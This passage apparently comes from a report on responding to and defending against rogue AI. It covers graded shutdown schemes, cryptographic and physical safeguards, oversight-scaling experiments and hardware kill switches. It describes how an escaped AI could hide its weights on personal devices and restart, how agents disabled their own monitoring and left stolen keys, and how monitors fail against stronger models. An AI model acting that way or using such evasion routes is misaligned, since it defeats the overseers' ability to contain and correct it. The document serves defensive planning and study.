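The exercise is weak evidence about how a rogue AI would behave, because RAND wrote the scenario and each run lasted only two hours. It is better evidence about how officials might respond. The Hugging Face break-in also raised the problem of attribution, on a much smaller scale. Both companies were willing to share what they knew, but two rival governments might not be.

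### A scheme of graded responses

Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the severity of the incident, so that authorities have choices between doing nothing and shutting down the power grid. He divides incidents into three classes. He also separates accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI deliberately resists control:

| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an AI that resists control |
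|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and required human checks | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, and dividing up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international help |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings become unsafe. A circuit breaker should disconnect the system if it fails or if someone tampers with it.

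An AI that resists control could adapt to a fixed rule, so Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate escalation. Officials would approve each step, with more senior officials deciding on the harsher ones. Each measure would stay in place until officials confirmed that the threat was gone. This is slower than an automatic response, but it allows for judgment. An automatic circuit breaker that wrongly tripped on one day in 1,000 would do so about once every three years, which might be acceptable for one data centre but not for a national power grid. For this reason, Gruetzemacher generally advises against making the most extreme measures automatic.

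The scheme depends on telling an accident from a deliberate attempt, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how. OpenAI still could not satisfactorily explain why its agents disabled their monitoring in October, although it had their written reasoning. Officials dealing with an AI on somebody else's servers would probably know less. It might be sensible to use the automatic stop first, where that would cause little disruption, and to assume that the AI is resisting control until an investigation shows otherwise.

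Gruetzemacher also suggests that authorities should use a class of measures only when the harm from an incident is roughly as great as the harm from those measures. If authorities counted only the harm already done, this rule would make them wait too long. An AI that had spent a month quietly copying itself might have done almost no damage, so authorities would have to estimate the harm it could do next.

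### A contained AI may return

Containment stops an AI from acting freely but does not necessarily destroy it. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities restore networks and power too soon, they may face the same threat again.

He describes an AI that splits its weights among many home computers and other personal devices before the authorities act. It also leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that restrictions are easing. The AI can then learn from its failed attempt. It would run very slowly across so many devices, but that might be enough for it to find better machines. The stolen key that OpenAI's agents left behind in July was a much simpler version of this problem.

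Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during the initial emergency, because it cannot cut off an AI's infrastructure as quickly as a network shutdown can. The surest solution would be to keep the restrictions indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts governments would do either unless the damage were already close to threatening human survival.

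### Ten practices from US agencies

In October 2026, three US agencies published advice on much smaller incidents. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general, including today's models. The ten practices fall into five stages:

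1. Prepare: build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
2. Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and test and secure the monitors themselves.
3. Respond: collect evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
4. Recover: check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
5. Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information with the public.

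Several of the detailed recommendations would have helped in the July break-in. The agencies advise developers to use machines once and discard them, which would make it harder for agents to leave messages or stolen keys for one another. They want developers to block channels that agents could use to copy model weights or run models unmonitored. They also recommend drills and agreed definitions of a near miss, which might have made OpenAI's staff take the June alert more seriously.

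Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart work. The agencies warn against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. METR's president had told Congress earlier that month that companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read.

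The practices are voluntary, and they offer much less help to the organisations that an agent attacks. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance "leaves victims dangerously exposed". The criticism seems partly fair. The agencies ask developers to accept reports from outsiders and coordinate with anyone affected, but a victim can only report an incident to the right company if it knows whose agent is responsible, and a company cannot warn anyone if it has not noticed that its agent escaped.

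In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had issued guidance on defensive measures as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more AI-driven attacks. But the roles of developers, deployers and users remain unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying them as future work.

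### How early an alarm must come

Gruetzemacher identifies a short period after an AI escapes when it does not yet have backup copies or many machines to choose from. During this period, responders can still stop it by cutting off a few known systems. After that, they must rely increasingly on measures like those Vermeer examined, which are more harmful and less likely to work.

Suppose an escaped AI starts in one organisation and the number of organisations it occupies doubles every day. If responders can clean at most 50 organisations at once, they have to act within about 5.6 days of the escape. If they need five days to identify the AI, agree on a response and carry it out, the alarm has to come within about 15 hours of the escape. If they need only one day, the alarm can come as late as about 4.6 days after the escape. Preparing the response in advance can therefore be as valuable as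 detecting the escape sooner.

Acting earlier also reduces the chance that a hidden copy survives. If responders have a 99% chance of removing every copy from each organisation, the overall risk grows quickly as the AI spreads:

| Days since escape | Organisations affected | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | about 8% |
| 5 | 32 | about 28% |
| 7 | 128 | about 72% |

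A real AI might spread much more slowly or in sudden jumps, and responders might do better or worse than this. But if a single surviving copy can start spreading again, the safest time for an alarm is before the AI has copied itself anywhere, for example when it first probes the network or tries to move its weights.

Such early signs are often ambiguous, like the June alert at OpenAI. Nobody would shut down a country's internet on that evidence, but pausing one test for a day is far less disruptive, so a company can do it even if most alarms turn out to be false.

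## Defences meant to hold against a superintelligence

An early alarm depends on people recognising a sign of trouble, and a superintelligence might avoid giving any sign they would understand. Some researchers have therefore looked for defences that would work even if nobody could understand what the AI was doing.

In 2025 two RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, suggested treating a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker. Engineers start by writing down exactly what the attacker can do, and then look for things it can't do. The argument has three premises:

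1. The limits of computation, information theory and physics apply to a superintelligence too.
2. People can build security on those limits.
3. This leaves the AI with uncertain methods, such as persuading a guard, which may fail or give it away.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater call this a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect containment is possible. They think a defence is worthwhile if it makes the AI use more time, computing power or energy and gives people a better chance of noticing the attack. RAND's research outline, *Planning and Preparedness*, still lists as an open question what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligence.

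### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. They assume AIvan is more capable at each stage, and Alice and Bob add a defence each time:

1. AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer. Alice and Bob move the keys offline.
2. AIvan can pick up the faint radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. They put the equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.
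3. AIvan can solve the mathematical problems behind ordinary encryption. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different problems that researchers think even a quantum computer could not solve quickly.
4. AIvan discovers new mathematics or physics that defeats this encryption as well. They use a one-time pad, a list of truly random letters or numbers that only the two of them have.

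AIvan's best remaining option may be to persuade Alice or Bob to reveal the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is never certain to work, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by splitting a secret among them. To split a key, for example, a company can give one employee a random string of letters and another the letters that must be added to it to produce the key. Each string is useless without the other, so AIvan would have to persuade both employees or trick them into combining their strings.

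### Why a one-time pad does not depend on the attacker's intelligence

To use a one-time pad, Alice numbers the letters of the alphabet from 0 to 25 and adds one random key letter to each letter of her message. If the total is 26 or more, she subtracts 26. With the key XMCK, the message STAY becomes PFCI. For the first letter, she adds S (18) and X (23) to get 41, then subtracts 26 to get 15, which is P. Bob has the same key and subtracts it to recover the message.

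AIvan sees PFCI and can try every key, but this doesn't help:

| If the key was | the message was |
|---|---|
| XMCK | STAY |
| DRHE | MOVE |
| IBRT | HELP |

There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible keys. Each one turns PFCI into a different string of four letters, so every four-letter message is possible. Alice chose the key at random, so every message had the same 1 in 456,976 chance of producing PFCI. If AIvan thought there was a 70% chance that Alice would write STAY, it should still think so after seeing PFCI. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length. Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker here, because the information it wants is not in the encrypted text.

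The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message, and never reused. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can subtract one encrypted text from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages, which is often enough to work out both. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of its one-time pads.

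The pad also doesn't hide from AIvan that Alice sent a message or roughly how long it was. If AIvan correctly guesses that the message says STAY, it can change PFCI so that Bob reads MOVE, by adding the difference between the two words. Alice can prevent this with a one-time authentication code, a short check value calculated from the message and a second secret key. She can make AIvan's chance of forging the code tiny, however much computing power it has.

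The main practical problem is delivering the keys. Two people can exchange a hard drive full of random numbers by hand, and it might last them for years. But for 1,000 organisations to communicate securely with one another, they would need 499,500 sets of keys, one for each pair. One-time pads are therefore realistic for a few vital links, such as orders to a weapons base, but not for the whole internet.

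### Encryption that relies on unproved assumptions

Most encryption is far more convenient, because a short key can protect any amount of data and two strangers can agree on a key over the internet. But its security depends on hardness assumptions, beliefs that no one can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but an ordinary computer has no known way to recover them quickly from their product.

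Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. But Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even if the answer were yes, the effect on encryption would depend on how efficiently anyone could solve the problems in practice.

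A 128-bit key shows why the difference between a limit and an assumption matters. It has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. The limits of computation protect Alice from this kind of search. But if someone found a mathematical shortcut that reduced the number of attempts to its square root, the same machine would finish in about 18 seconds. A superintelligence could do this without breaking any law of computation if it found a shortcut that people had missed.

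AI systems have already found some cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers had used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a post-quantum method for signing digital messages. They also found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

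Of these two results, the HAWK attack is easier to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it works. The AES attack is a subtler improvement in speed. A computer-checked proof can help confirm it, but human experts may still have to check that the proof proves the right statement.

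The findings disclosed in December matter more, because they concern encryption that people already rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs would not remove them. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both now plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

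Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Replacing the encryption also won't protect messages that someone has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, points out that these private findings are separate from the lattice research that Anthropic published on 30 November. A lattice is a regular grid of points, often in hundreds of dimensions, and much post-quantum encryption relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in one. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, says that the proposed attack on certain lattices would need a quantum computer and an astronomical amount of computing to threaten systems in use. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but an independent group of cryptographers reached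 a similar conclusion. According to Knodel, the group found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks on the main post-quantum standards.

The post-quantum standards have therefore held up so far, but they too rest on unproved assumptions. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's defences differ a lot in this respect:

| Defence | What it relies on | Could a cleverer attacker defeat the principle? |
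|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factoring is hard | Yes, with a better method or a quantum computer |
| Post-quantum encryption | Other problems are hard | Possibly, with a better method |
| Faraday cage | Known physics | Only with unknown physics |
| One-time pad | Information theory | No |
| Splitting a key at random | Information theory | No |

Knodel recommends using a variety of encryption methods and designing systems so that engineers can replace any of them quickly. Alice could also encrypt each message twice, using methods that rely on different mathematical problems. If each method had a 10% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1%. The failures would probably not be independent against a superintelligence, because an AI good enough at mathematics to break one method might well break the other.

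### Getting around a hard problem

An AI may not need to solve the hard problem. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post from 2023, argues that we can learn little from computational complexity theory about the practical limits of intelligence. When computer scientists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no method can solve every case quickly as the cases get larger. An AI may have only one case to solve, and that case may have a pattern that makes it easier. An approximate answer may also be enough. For example, finding the shortest route through 1,000 towns can be very hard, but a route that is 1% longer is good enough for a lorry driver.

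According to the post, some encryption is likely to resist even a superintelligence, but this probably wouldn't matter much. An AI that could take apart a person and their computer would not need to crack the keys to their bitcoin wallet. An AI without that ability could wait for the owner to type in the password.

Physics also limits how well an AI could plan. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale outcomes. Some of these uncertainties are atomic and can't be removed. If an error grows tenfold every second, measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely extends a prediction by only three seconds. This supports Vermeer and Heitzenrater's claim that the AI would have to accept some risk of failure, particularly if its plan depended on the reactions of many different people.

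But an AI can be far from omniscient and still be much more capable than humanity. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagines an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, thinking at 100 times human speed and controlling trillions of robots. No law of nature obviously rules this out. The first premise of the RAND proposal is correct, but it doesn't establish much by itself, because whether the limits help depends on how much an AI could do without reaching them.

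### Failures of construction and people

A one-time pad is secure in theory, but somebody has to generate the numbers, store them and read the message. Any of these tasks can go wrong even if the mathematics is sound. Between 2006 and 2008, for example, a programming mistake in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, limited its encryption software to about 32,000 possible keys of each type. The keys looked random, but an ordinary computer could try them all. A pad made by similarly faulty software would be easy to break.

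Disconnecting a computer from the internet has not always been enough either. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems were offline. It probably got in on a USB drive. A Faraday cage blocks radio signals but doesn't stop an employee from carrying information out. A limit on outgoing data may not help if the AI only needs to send a short password.

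Human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards in the RAND proposal, so it would be strange to expect a typical installation to stop a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could rightly reply that these were failures to apply the principles properly, and that better engineering would prevent many of them. But defenders would still need to know that they had prevented enough. They can test a system against people and current AI models, but they have no superintelligence to test it against and could not safely use one if they did.

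Alice and Bob's problem is also easier than most that defenders face. Alice and Bob have one secret, and both can stop sending messages if they feel unsafe. A hospital or an electricity company has thousands of machines that must keep exchanging information. An AI that wanted power might also have little interest in reading secrets. It could instead give orders under a false name, or do useful work until people put it in charge.

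### Speed, scale and new weapons

Engineers have to keep re-evaluating security as systems and attackers change, which can take years. If AI abilities improved from roughly human level to far beyond it within a few months, they might not finish in time. The defences would have to be in place beforehand, while many officials and companies doubt that the danger is real and have other uses for the money.

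Defenders would also have a great deal to protect. An AI might not have to defeat every army if it could kill 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and frighten the rest into obeying it. To prevent this, they would have to secure nuclear weapons in nine countries, along with chemical and biological weapons, drinking water, food supplies, chemical plants and millions of vehicles. Putting several trustworthy people in charge of each is feasible for nuclear weapons, but much harder for everything else.

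New weapons are a further problem. Someone who had tried to secure every weapon in 1935 would have had no reason to guard uranium, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. An AI that made an equally important discovery could use materials that nobody had thought to protect. Encryption would not prevent this, and a disconnected computer would help only if the AI was still confined to it.

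Defences around weapons and infrastructure would give some protection against dangerous AI from any developer. Even if they couldn't stop a superintelligence, they might stop a weaker system from causing a disaster first.

### Routes that nobody listed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who played the AI-box games, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more general argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that someone playing a much stronger chess program can predict that it will win but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. They think the biggest surprises would come in areas that humans understand poorly, such as the workings of the mind.

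This is a serious problem for targeted security, which starts with a list of routes. The defenders might reasonably believe they had blocked every route, because any they missed would be one that none of them had thought of. This has already happened on a small scale. Experts reviewed AISI's Zero Energy network and left no deliberate way in, but OpenAI's models still found a way in.

The chess comparison is limited because chess players start with equal forces, and neither can add pieces or change the rules. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces at the start can lose to a beginner, and an AI confined to one building might be at a similar disadvantage against the rest of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the AI to overcome that disadvantage, but the comparison does not show that it could.

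Defenders also don't need to list every route if they can guard a chokepoint. They might not know how an AI would take over a factory, but they know the factory needs electricity. Guarding a chokepoint answers the argument better than a longer list would. However, it works only if the AI can't replace what it has lost, and an unknown invention might let it do so.

### Physical delays, long plans and AI defenders

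One reply from people who think a defence is possible is that faster thinking does not speed up everything else. If a project needed ten months of thinking and two months of experiments, an AI that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the experiments would still take two months. Building factories and growing living cells also take time, and people might notice the deliveries or the electricity use.

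Commenters on the 2023 forum post disagreed about how much this would help. One thought that the most alarming scenarios require an AI to get a complicated plan right on the first attempt, which may be impossible. The author replied that an AI could also learn by trial and error, and would need far fewer attempts than a human. Some experiments might also be quick and cheap. Physical delays probably protect most against an AI that needs to invent a new weapon, and least against one that can hack into existing machines.

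Another reply is that long plans give defenders many chances to notice something, though a superintelligence would presumably be better at hiding than today's agents. If a monitor's chance of detecting each step of a ten-step plan fell from 0.2 to 0.01, its chance of detecting at least one step would fall from about 89% to about 10%.

The most important reply is that defenders will have strong AI too. They could use it to repair software, watch for intrusions and look for routes that people had missed. If an attacking AI can find such a route, a defending AI of similar ability may find it first. Some people think only another superintelligence could stop a superintelligence, which would make every other defence secondary.

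This reply assumes that people can trust the defending AI. If it is a copy of the attacker, or was trained similarly, it may have the same aims and deliberately overlook what the attacker does. Even an honest copy might have the same blind spots. If developers knew how to build a superintelligence they could safely put in charge of security, they would already have solved much of the problem that made the defences necessary. Such a system would still be valuable against AI built by less careful developers, if it were ready in time.

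The alternative is to use a weaker AI that people have better reasons to trust, but it would have to supervise or resist a system more capable than itself.

### Experiments with weaker overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this disadvantage. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one model acted as the overseer and another tried to get past it.

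Their analysis uses Elo ratings, which were developed to rank chess players. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

In a game without draws, this is the chance of winning. Two equal players each have a 50% chance. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%. It is about 24% with a gap of 200 points and about 1% with a gap of 800.

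A model's general rating does not directly determine how well it does in a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how quickly skill at overseeing and skill at getting past an overseer rose with general ability in each game. If ratings in a game rose only half as fast as general ratings, a 400-point gap in general rating would become a 200-point gap in that game, and the weaker model would have about a 24% chance of winning.

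They also studied nested oversight, in which people use a trusted model to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that model to supervise the next, and so on. With a total general gap of 400 points, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
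| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain a hostile AI in a simulated conflict | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the gap was larger. Debate may have gone best because it is easier to defend a true answer than a false one. The other games more closely resemble the problem of stopping an AI from gaining power, and the overseer usually failed in them.

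In nested oversight, a long chain of AI overseers is not automatically safer than a short one, because every step has to succeed. If neither side has a built-in advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps of 200 gives each step a 24% chance of success, so both succeed only about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a single step. If overseeing is easy enough to be worth an extra 400 points, one step has a 50% chance of success, two steps have about 58%, and four have about 52%.

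These numbers are a useful warning, but they are not the odds of controlling a superintelligence. The games were simple, and the general ratings came from a public website where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, which doesn't measure skill at sabotage. Nobody knows how many points ahead a superintelligence would be, or whether the same pattern would continue that far. Real overseers may also get several chances. With a 10% chance of success at each of ten independent attempts, an overseer would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, but the attempts would be far from independent if the AI had learned how to fool the overseer.

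The results suggest that defenders should try to give overseers easier tasks, since a weaker overseer does much better on them. For example, checking whether a machine has a valid permit is far easier than working out what a superintelligence is planning.

### Limits built into robots and power plants

Gruetzemacher proposes building such limits into equipment before an emergency. He wants experts to list the conditions that would make a loss of control irreversible, and then change the world so that those conditions can't arise. Recovery might still be extremely costly, but people would keep some means of stopping the AI. He draws on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work and gives two examples.

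The first defence is that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive authorisation from a system that people control. The robots' hardware would enforce this, so new software could not override it. For example, a control centre might send each robot a digitally signed permit every day. A separate chip in the robot would check the signature and cut power to the motors if no valid permit arrived.

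*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots, including drones and self-driving vehicles, under an attacker's control. In one of its scenarios, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads that emergency services need. The attack endangers a million people and disrupts about a third of US container shipping capacity.

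If permits last 24 hours, a hijacked robot could keep working for up to a day after people stop issuing them, which is more than enough time to attack a port. Ten-minute permits would let people stop the robots much sooner, but a brief network failure could then halt ambulances and hospital equipment too. Dangerous machines could have shorter permits than floor cleaners, although a hijacker might then choose the floor cleaners because they would keep working longer.

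A signed permit also depends on cryptography that nobody has proved secure. In July, AI helped researchers weaken HAWK, a signature scheme of the kind a robot might use. If the signature scheme were fixed in the hardware and an AI later broke it, the AI could issue permits to every robot of that model. Manufacturers could avoid this by storing a list of random codes in each robot. Ten years of daily codes, at 32 bytes each, would need only about 117 kilobytes. However, an AI that managed to read a robot's chip would have all the codes stored on it.

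Refusing permits could stop robots known to be hijacked, but the permit system does little to detect a hijacking. If a hijacked robot behaved normally until the day of the attack, the people issuing permits would probably keep renewing its permit. The control centre would also be an obvious target, since anyone who captured it could keep hijacked robots running or stop all the others.

Vermeer and colleagues suggest some measures that don't rely on permits. Manufacturers could design robots for particular jobs, since a machine that can only mop floors is of limited use to a hijacker. Governments could set minimum security standards and ban especially dangerous combinations of abilities, such as high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI. Vermeer and colleagues admit that most such restrictions would have economic costs, because many customers want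 a robot that can do many jobs.

Gruetzemacher's second example is that large power plants and electricity networks should have a fast physical shutdown that people control and nobody can disable by hacking. Restarting would require at least two people to prove their identity in person. A hand-operated switch that physically breaks a circuit is a good defence against a superintelligence because it has no software to attack. An AI would have to stop people from reaching the switch, or persuade them not to use it.

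This measure seems more practical than robot permits, since there are far fewer large power plants than robots, and many plants already have manual controls. It would still miss solar panels, batteries and private generators, which could keep some of an AI's machines running. Operators would also hesitate to cut off electricity that people need to survive. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food, medical supplies and backup power in advance, so that leaders could order a shutdown without expecting it to cause another catastrophe.

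He acknowledges that his examples need more technical detail, that a complete list of dangerous conditions would require many experts and constant revision, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. He also assumes that systems which are secure today would resist a superintelligence, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer only as a hypothesis. Many of the measures would have a limited effect unless most countries adopted them, because an AI could still threaten a country with strict rules by using robots and power plants elsewhere.
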